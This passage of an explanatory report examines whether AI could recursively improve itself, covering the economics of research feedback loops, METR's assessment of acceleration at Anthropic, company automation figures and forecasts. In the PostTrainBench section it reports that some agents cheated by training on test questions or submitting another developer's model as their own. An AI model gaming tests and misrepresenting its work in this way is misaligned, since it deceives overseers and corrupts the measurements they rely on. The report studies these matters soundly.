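One reply was that this cost might arise only once, if a model designed a successor that was much easier to improve, but nobody knows whether such a design exists. Another was that a model can improve its harness without retraining, so a strong model with poor tools and prompts could still improve suddenly. The most serious reply was that AI might find more efficient ways to train. A model that works much faster than people could do years' worth of theoretical research before it trained anything, and human researchers have already made training far more efficient. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability in pretraining falls by two-thirds each year. So far, developers have mostly used such savings to train better models rather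 than to finish training sooner.

In March 2025, training a leading model took about three months, and one to two years passed between frontier models, according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson. Companies have disclosed little about their training compute since 2024, so public figures for newer runs are poor. As a rough illustration, renting 100,000 AI chips at $2 an hour each for 90 days would cost about $430 million.

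The final run is also a small part of the cost of a round, most of which goes to finding out what to train. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with the rest going to experiments and other training that never reached a product. At that ratio, a $430 million run would come with nearly $4 billion of other computing.

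If AI research were already accelerating by itself, retraining would slow the acceleration but not stop it. Davidson supposes that AI has taken over the research and that software efficiency must double five times before the pace of progress doubles. Retraining raises this to six, because one more doubling has to go into halving the length of the training run. His simulation gave a larger effect. With an initial training run of 100 days, the equations reached infinite capability (the point where they stop being meaningful) after 5 months without retraining and 16 months with it. With an initial run of 30 days, retraining increased the time from 5 months to only 10. The simulation assumes that AI takes over research suddenly, while training runs are still long, whereas the simpler calculation assumes that runs get shorter along the way. Both also assume a feedback loop strong enough to make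 progress accelerate, which is more doubtful.

### When small trials mislead

Developers avoid most full-size runs by testing ideas on small models. If runs with a thousandth of the computing power reliably predicted full-size results, a company could test a thousand ideas for the price of one frontier run. But some methods help only at large scale.

Suppose the loss is 10 ÷ C^0.1 with an old method and 12 ÷ C^0.12 with a new one, where C is the computing power used. At C = 1,000, the old method has a loss of 5.01 and the new one 5.24, so researchers who ran only a small trial would reject the new method. At C = 1,000,000, the losses are 2.51 and 2.29, and the new method is better. Running trials at several sizes would reveal the trend, but noisy results make it easy to misjudge the point at which the new method overtakes the old one.

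This seems to matter in practice. A 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, estimated that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. To show what this could mean for self-improvement, Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer gets more chips. If real algorithms behaved at all like this, a model that did brilliant research on a fixed number of chips would soon stop benefiting from it. There is a more hopeful explanation, which is that researchers have looked for methods that suit large models because their companies kept building larger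 ones. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have found different methods.

### Adding up the gains

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can do 80 days' worth of the work ten times as fast. Those 80 days shrink to 8, the other 20 stay as they are, and the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast. If AI did its part instantly, 20 days would still remain, so the project could never go more than five times as fast. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law:

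overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share left alone + share sped up ÷ how much faster it goes)

Compounding depends just as much on how the gains change from one round to the next. The table shows how a model's performance grows from a starting value of 1 if every round adds 10%, and how it grows if the gain starts at 10% and halves each round.

| Rounds | 10% every round | 10%, then 5%, then 2.5% and so on |
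|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.21 |

After two rounds, the two models differ by only about 5%, which a small test could easily miss. Large gains in the first or second round are therefore weak evidence about gains in the tenth.

The length of a round matters too. Ten rounds that each add 10% take two and a half years at three months each, but ten weeks at one week each. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, calls this length the generation time and shows how much it affects growth in capability. If the first round takes two years and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into four years. But if rounds have a minimum length, only finitely many fit into any period, and capability stays finite however much each round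 adds.

Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. The harness (the prompts and tools around a model) can improve in seconds, but it is a small part of what makes a model good at research, so he expects those gains to run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change. Better pretraining takes months, and a new way of making chips can take decades. He thinks growth could plausibly speed up while rounds get shorter, then settle at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off. This would still be a dramatic change, because if AI made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would happen every year.

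### Can research labour replace computing power?

Amdahl's law assumes that the slow part of the work stays the same size. If experiments are the slow part, researchers might shrink it by thinking harder about which ones to run, or by designing smaller ones. How far they can do this determines what a company would gain from adding millions of AI researchers but no more chips.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If K is computing power for research and L is research labour, human and AI together, a standard formula that gives them equal weight is

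research effort = (½ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L. With computing power (K) fixed at 1, quadrupling labour (L) doubles the result.

| Labour | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

When σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, is below 1, the two are complements, and extra researchers soon lack the computing power to run their experiments. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and adding researchers can keep increasing research effort even if computing power is fixed.

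In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over those years, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. In the simplest version of the model, each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing power went with 2.58% more computing power per employee. That makes σ about 2.6, so labour and computing power would be good substitutes.

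Their other version counts frontier-size experiments instead of raw computing power. Models grew so quickly that one such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies still shifted their spending towards computing power, which suggests that they needed the experiments and couldn't use extra staff instead. The estimate of σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would be useless without extra experiments. Which version is right depends on whether researchers need a certain amount of calculation or experiments close to the size of the best models.

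The data can't settle this, because there are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and the headcounts include staff who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a single report about OpenAI. This keeps the number of frontier experiments constant in their data, which makes the estimate of −0.10 especially doubtful. The later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's compute went to work other than final runs suggests a very different ratio. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't distort the results if the true ratio were constant across companies and years, but nobody has shown that it was.

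In November 2026, METR reported a marked acceleration at Anthropic. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argued that AI labour had already roughly doubled the speed of progress without running short of computing power. He thinks this rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but not a bottleneck that appears later. The table supports his caution, since effort can nearly double even at σ = 0.5. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers extra computing power for experiments a likely cause of the acceleration. If so, the doubling is weaker evidence of what AI labour can do alone.

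### Do ideas get harder to find?

Whether gains compound also depends on the return to research, which is how much progress a given increase in effort produces. If AI does all the research and computing power is not a constraint, making algorithms twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, which doubles research effort. The next doubling in efficiency then comes sooner if it takes less than twice as much work as the last one.

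If each doubling of the AI workforce takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the doubled workforce can do it in three-quarters of the time. If the first doubling took 12 months, the next would take 9 months, the one after that just under 7, and so on. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, every doubling takes 12 months. If each takes three times as much, the next two take 18 and then 27 months, so progress slows down even though AI is doing all the work.

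In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. Software may be different. Eth and Davidson (2025, *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*) think the evidence shows that automated research could overcome diminishing returns. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more pessimistic. They found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of it had become more expensive, and they concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find (reported in Smith 2026, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*).

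A simple way to estimate the return is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Companies' staff has grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If effort and efficiency both triple every year, the return is 1, the break-even point between progress speeding up and slowing down. But estimates of algorithmic progress range from threefold to tenfold a year, and a tenfold rate would raise the return to about 2.1.

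### The economics of recursive self-improvement

Cunningham and colleagues combine these quantities in one condition. They ask when progress would accelerate without any growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. It happens if

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The capability measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. Doubling algorithmic efficiency is estimated to add about 4.5 points. If the return to research is 1, research effort must also double over those 4.5 points to keep the pace from falling, a rise of roughly 15% per point.

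The best available comparison falls short of that. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was still unclear whether AI helped engineers. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is probably too high because people tend to overestimate such gains and labour is only one input to research. A survey by METR found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or only 2% to 4% per point.

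The loop seems more likely than not to be too weak at present, but that conclusion is fragile. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and a 9% response would exceed it. The 9% is also an average over more than a year. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last 4, the average would still be 9%, but each of those last 4 points would have added 19%, enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues think the response has been rising, and two of them wrote in a note for METR that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

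Their other models show how an acceleration could begin and then stop, or remain narrow. AI might improve only some of the algorithms that training depends on. If a model needs two processes and the
 computation they require adds up, reducing one to almost nothing still leaves all of the other, as in Amdahl's law. Some algorithms also have little room to improve. Code that already reaches half of a chip's possible speed can become at most twice as fast. The result would be a growth spurt that could look like the start of an explosion while it lasted. AI could also become much better at optimising algorithms without becoming much better at work that is harder to check, so AI research would speed up far more than the rest of the economy.

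Better models earn more revenue or attract more investment, which pays for the chips and data used to build still better models. This feedback already happens within AI companies, and it could make progress accelerate even if software feedback alone were too weak. But it is slower than software feedback because chips need factories and electricity, and local opposition to data centers could slow it further.

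### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

In his essay *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects newsletter, March 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to AI development and expects large gains from them. But he thinks friction will grow with the number of agents and the amount of computing power, so progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential curve.

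Lambert's main worry is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at lowering a single number, such as the loss on a test set, but a lower loss doesn't guarantee a more useful model. The best researchers make many ideas work together without damaging anything else. In post-training, he says, over 90% of the challenge is in the last 1% to 3% of performance. He recalls that automated machine learning caused similar excitement during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, but never changed his job.

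He also expects little from adding more agents. Copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions, and few people could think of 300 useful tasks for agents every day. Finally, he expects people to keep deciding who gets computing power. Small optimisations cost less than $1 million a day, but he doubts that any company would hand billions of dollars' worth of chips to fully autonomous AI systems.

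In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) disputes the claim about narrowness. He points out that AI research has many measures a machine can check, such as the loss on unseen text or how quickly a model masters a new video game. Methods that raise such scores often turn out to be general. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, for translation. Patel also cites a study he ran with a Princeton student, in which better data explained more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than better architectures did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering and synthetic text, which AI researchers can work on without expertise in other fields.

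This is a good answer for pretraining but a weaker one for post-training, where companies still buy problems and marking schemes from experts. A model could also improve every measure on Patel's list and still be poor at choosing what to research next. Lambert's point about people running out of tasks seems weaker, since models can propose tasks themselves. He expects roughly linear progress based on his judgment of how several kinds of friction will add up, but he doesn't estimate their size.

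### Naam's case and his measures

The futurist Ramez Naam (2026) applies the model by Cunningham and colleagues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September, and concludes that the feedback loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that AI can still automate only short pieces of research, that each improvement in AI yields a smaller speed-up than the last, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more chips and money. He sees no sign of acceleration so far, but warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

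Naam's multiple depends heavily on the measure of how much AI helps researchers. With the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, the loop would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger. With a 1.4-fold gain, it would need to be about 7 times stronger, which is within Naam's range. The lower gain may well be closer to the truth, but choosing between the two requires better productivity data, which the model can't provide.

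Naam later compared forecasts with the tasks that models complete inside OpenAI and Google, but this leaves the same question open, because task length doesn't measure how much the models speed up research. A scientist whose assistant handles only one-hour jobs may still get twice as much done if there are enough of those jobs.

The claim that progress hadn't accelerated has held up less well. METR's November report described an acceleration at Anthropic that began in late 2025, but it relied on the company's own capability index and on unpublished data, so outsiders couldn't have seen the acceleration in September and still can't fully check it. Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the scale. A steady rise of 10 points a year on the ECI is linear, but the same rise is exponential growth in the model by Cunningham and colleagues, where capability is the exponential of the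 score. Ord argues that for this reason a curve that bends upwards on one reasonable scale can bend downwards on another, and that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. He suggests that companies also report how long their rounds take, because that doesn't depend on the choice of capability scale.

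## How much of the loop AI companies have automated

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of the work of building new models is done by their existing ones. Nearly all the figures cover agents that write code and run experiments for a successor, not models that change their own weights. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind measure different things, and in autumn 2026 they reached different conclusions.

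### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code, not their quality.

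In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. Their median estimate was that they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey in another Anthropic report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Controlled trials would be better, but in February METR (2026) reported that its own trials of AI's effect on software developers were becoming unreliable, though newer models did seem to speed the developers up.

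Anthropic has a more direct test of research skill, which it repeats with each new model. It gives Claude a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The comparison between models is fair because they all start from the same code, but the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient that code was. The program that trains a leading model has already had years of optimisation, so a gain close to 52-fold is very unlikely there. AlphaEvolve's improvement to Gemini's training software, for example, cut training time by 1%.

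The speed test comes with a goal and a way to measure success. To test how well Claude chooses what to do next, Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher had taken a detour. Various Claude models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

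People had by definition chosen badly at those moments. Anthropic therefore ran the test on 127 other moments, at which the researcher's next move had been a good one, and there the models won only about 20% of the time. Suppose a share w of all decisions are of the first kind. If Mythos Preview made every decision, it would do better than the researcher in

0.64 × w + 0.20 × (1 − w)

of cases, which passes one half only when w is above 68%. Researchers probably don't go wrong that often. The model could still be a useful adviser, provided someone can tell in advance which decisions need a second opinion. The rise from 51% to 64% is encouraging for Anthropic's view that judgment is improving, although with 129 cases it is only about twice the standard error of the difference if the two results are treated as independent.

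Anthropic's most ambitious example is a project in which Claude agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score runs from a floor, the weak supervisor's own performance, to a ceiling, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers:

share of the gap recovered = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling in about a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, these would be results of 64.6% and 79.4%. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another.

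This is probably the best published example of AI doing alignment research. But 800 hours is about ten times what two people work in a week, so the comparison is not between equal amounts of effort. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The most important limitation for self-improvement is that the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, since an idea that works only on small models won't improve the successor model.

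### METR's investigation at Anthropic

These figures describe parts of the work and don't show whether Anthropic's models are getting better faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside attempt to find out. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

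METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025. METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
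| AECI with other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Earlier scores for Anthropic's models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the estimate was about 1.7 before Anthropic's latest internal models were added. It adds that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single jump with Mythos and no change in the rate of progress.

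A one-time jump and a lasting faster rate would mean different things for recursive self-improvement. If an index normally rises 15 points a year and one unusually large model adds 10 points at once, the index rises 25 points that year, or 1.7 times the usual amount, then 15 again the next year. If AI were speeding up its own development, the faster rate would persist and perhaps grow. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of notes on LessWrong, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data quite well. On that fit, progress still accelerated, but by less than the headline figure.

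*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. How much AI adds depends on which row of the table is right. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI adds 72% to the old pace, and if it is 1.4 times as fast, AI adds 32%.

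Progress can also speed up without AI doing the research, for example through a new training method. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures that coincided with the first reasoning models in 2024, which developers had trained to work through problems step by step. Epoch cautioned that progress may have sped up less on tasks with answers that are hard to verify, and METR's estimate is similarly restricted to well-specified tasks. Retellings tend to omit this restriction. AP (2026), for example, reported simply that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

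Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. It also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This finding bears most directly on whether the gains will compound, but outsiders cannot verify it because, as Mowshowitz notes, the analysis of bottlenecks is among the redacted parts.

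METR's view deserves some trust here because confidential data seems to have changed its staff's minds rather than confirmed what they already believed. Mowshowitz recalls that the staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private about how much AI had sped up its research. In August, it said publicly that the speedup was considerable but less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, although Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review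 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind reached the opposite conclusion about itself. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and that some components of the work are becoming automated but humans remain involved. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing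 power and organisational investment.

A few weeks later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement had been a major factor in the lab's recent gains. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) describes AI systems that help researchers design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug successor models. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November, and Kavukcuoglu credited the same methods with the faster schedule. He said Google would keep human oversight of the process, and he didn't claim it ran by itself.

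Both statements can be true if each advance takes more work than the last, because AI could then contribute a great deal to each new model while progress stays on its old trend. Four releases in five weeks are weak evidence of faster research, since a company can produce several sizes of model from one research effort. Something may have changed between October and late November, but the October report is the better source on whether progress at Google has accelerated, because a measured index is much stronger evidence than an interview.

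OpenAI has published the most about everyday use of AI in research. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", an AI system that can take on clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but the company expected a smaller speedup in overall progress.

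Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes one of OpenAI's measures as more than three days of research output from agents for each day that a human researcher works. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* gives the figure as 3.1 and interprets it more carefully, as how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. That reading seems right, because a researcher with agents readily available will run checks and side experiments that nobody would have spent a human day on, and the measure counts these as much as essential work.

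OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), showed that the agents' performance varied widely by task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, and 79% of checks on training runs. They failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. Some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, which would come to nearly $6 million over 250 working days.

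Naam uses the same disclosures to argue that forecasters have badly overestimated AI. Extrapolating from METR's data, he estimates that the best models on 1 September should have been able to complete 26.7-hour tasks at 80% reliability. He says this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal figures of about 12 and 9 minutes.

Agents manage 46% of tasks lasting several hours but reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 12 minutes. Both figures can be true if success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so that agents finish some very long tasks and fail at some short ones. An organisation can work well with such agents if its researchers discard the failures, but a closed loop can't rely on researchers to do this. If a round consisted of ten steps and the agents got each one right 80% of the time, they would complete the round without an error about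 11% of the time.

Naam can say much less about Anthropic because it hasn't released comparable data. He considers the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead. That would also explain why METR found an acceleration at Anthropic while Google found none internally, but so would differences between the companies' capability indexes. The evidence can't distinguish between these explanations until Anthropic publishes task results like OpenAI's, or OpenAI and Google allow an investigation like METR's.

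### Agents that post-train a model

Company figures combine many kinds of work. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, March 2026) tests agents on one task that is much closer to self-improvement. An agent gets a small pretrained model, a target benchmark and ten hours on a single H100 graphics processor, and has to train the model to score higher on the benchmark. The agent finds or writes the data, chooses the method and runs the experiments itself.

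The best agent's models averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' own post-trained versions of the same models. Agents could do better than the developers on a narrow target. One agent raised a Gemma model with 4 billion weights to 89% on a test of using software tools, where Google's own version scored 67%. But Google had to make its version good at many things, while the agent only had to improve the score on this test.

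Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, or by downloading a model that somebody else had already post-trained and submitting it as their own. A person reading the logs can disqualify such a run, but a loop that kept whichever model scored highest would have kept these models.

Much stronger agents have appeared since March, so the 23.2% is a poor guide to what agents could do in December 2026. A-Evolve-Training came eighth out of roughly 4,000 entries with a 30-billion-parameter model, which is a better indication of what is possible with several weeks and a well-defined goal. In both cases, people chose the target before the agents started.

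### Forecasts that rest on the acceleration

METR's assessment led several forecasters to expect much faster progress. Ajeya Cotra gives the most explicit calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have far more than doubled the researchers' speed. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

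1. Progress comes from two sources, better algorithms and more training compute. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve more than twice as fast for the total to double. Suppose each source used to contribute half. Compute still contributes its half, so algorithms must now contribute one and a half, three times as much as before. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds, they need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.
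2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. She assumes that the two matter about equally, so that research effort is the square root of their product. With computing power fixed, labour then has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep progress at its new pace, the boost from AI has to go on growing, and after several months she guesses that it must be about 10 times.

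Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. She compares it to researchers living through ten days for every day outside. Her simple extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year if better models speed up the researchers further and those researchers build still better models.

The calculation is useful because its assumptions are visible. The most important is in the second step, which sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power at 1, though the available data can't determine that number. If it were 0.5, extra labour could at most double research effort on a fixed supply of computing power, so a 2.5-fold speed-up would be impossible without more computing power for experiments. Anthropic may well have had more, in which case AI's boost to labour could be much less than 10 times. The staff's figure of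 12 is weak support for the 10-fold estimate, because people tend to overestimate such gains. The result would also be far smaller if the true acceleration were closer to 1.4 times than 2. At 1.4 times, with compute and algorithms contributing equally, algorithms would have to improve 1.8 times as fast, and labour would have to rise about 3.2 times before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

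The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026). All the authors now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the author with the earliest forecast gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors now put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. The main reason for the shorter forecasts is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab.

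Mowshowitz quotes a third forecast, in which the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data and predicts that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. These forecasts agree, but they aren't independent. They all depend heavily on evidence from Anthropic, so an error in measuring its progress would affect every one.

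They also assume that AI will learn to do the remaining tasks about as quickly as it learned the ones it can already do. Anthropic defends this by arguing that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart. Research judgment might also be an ability that models lack now but later acquire. This is plausible, and the test of next steps gives it slight support. But choosing the next step in somebody else's investigation is a much smaller decision than choosing what to investigate.

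### What people still do

The companies' accounts are fairly consistent about which work remains with people, even though they disagree about how much faster everything else has become.

| Part of a round | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing goals | Suggests next steps and hypotheses | Set research priorities and choose problems |
| Supplying tasks and data | Generates training data | Decide what to reward, write scoring rules, buy expert problems |
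| Running experiments | Writes code, runs and times trials, repairs failures | Step in when the agents get stuck |
| Training the model | Tunes settings, debugs, checks runs | Steer and correct the work |
| Judging results | Reviews code and grades other models' work | Decide which results to trust and which ideas to pursue |
| Approving large runs | No final decisions | Decide whether to scale up, pause or release |

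Choosing goals may take people only a small share of the hours spent on research, and Anthropic suggests that this share is already in single digits. If it were 5% of the work and AI did the rest instantly, research could go 20 times as fast, even with people still choosing the goals. But this assumes that people could set goals 20 times as fast without choosing worse ones, and Anthropic reports that its staff already have far more new ideas and projects than they can pursue.

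It is harder to assess how far the companies have automated the supply of tasks, because they say little about it. Models generate much of the training data, but a task also needs a standard of success. In Anthropic's research project, the agents could work on their own for hundreds of hours because people had written a rubric that turned a vague question about supervision into a number. Where the goal is hard to express as a number, this preparation may be most of the intellectual work, and counts of code or agent hours don't include it.

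Judging results is already slowing Anthropic down. An engineer who used to spend half a day a week reviewing code would need four days to review eight times as much with the same care. Anthropic therefore has Claude review every proposed change before it is merged. In a retrospective test, Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website, which makes it a valuable addition to human review even though it would have missed the rest.

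AI also judges some of the evidence about AI. A Claude model decides whether each coding session succeeded, and by that measure success on the most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Another Claude model picked the winners in the comparison of next steps. Anthropic checked that comparison for bias with a second set of cases, but a check that relies on the same judge may miss any blind spots the judge shares with the model it is judging.

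Unlike the other jobs, approving large runs is one that people keep mainly by choice. OpenAI states that people decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Approval can be quick. If it takes a day for a three-month training run, removing the person would save about 1% of the time. A company could therefore have people approve every large run, which would keep the loop open, and still do research almost as fast as if the loop were closed.
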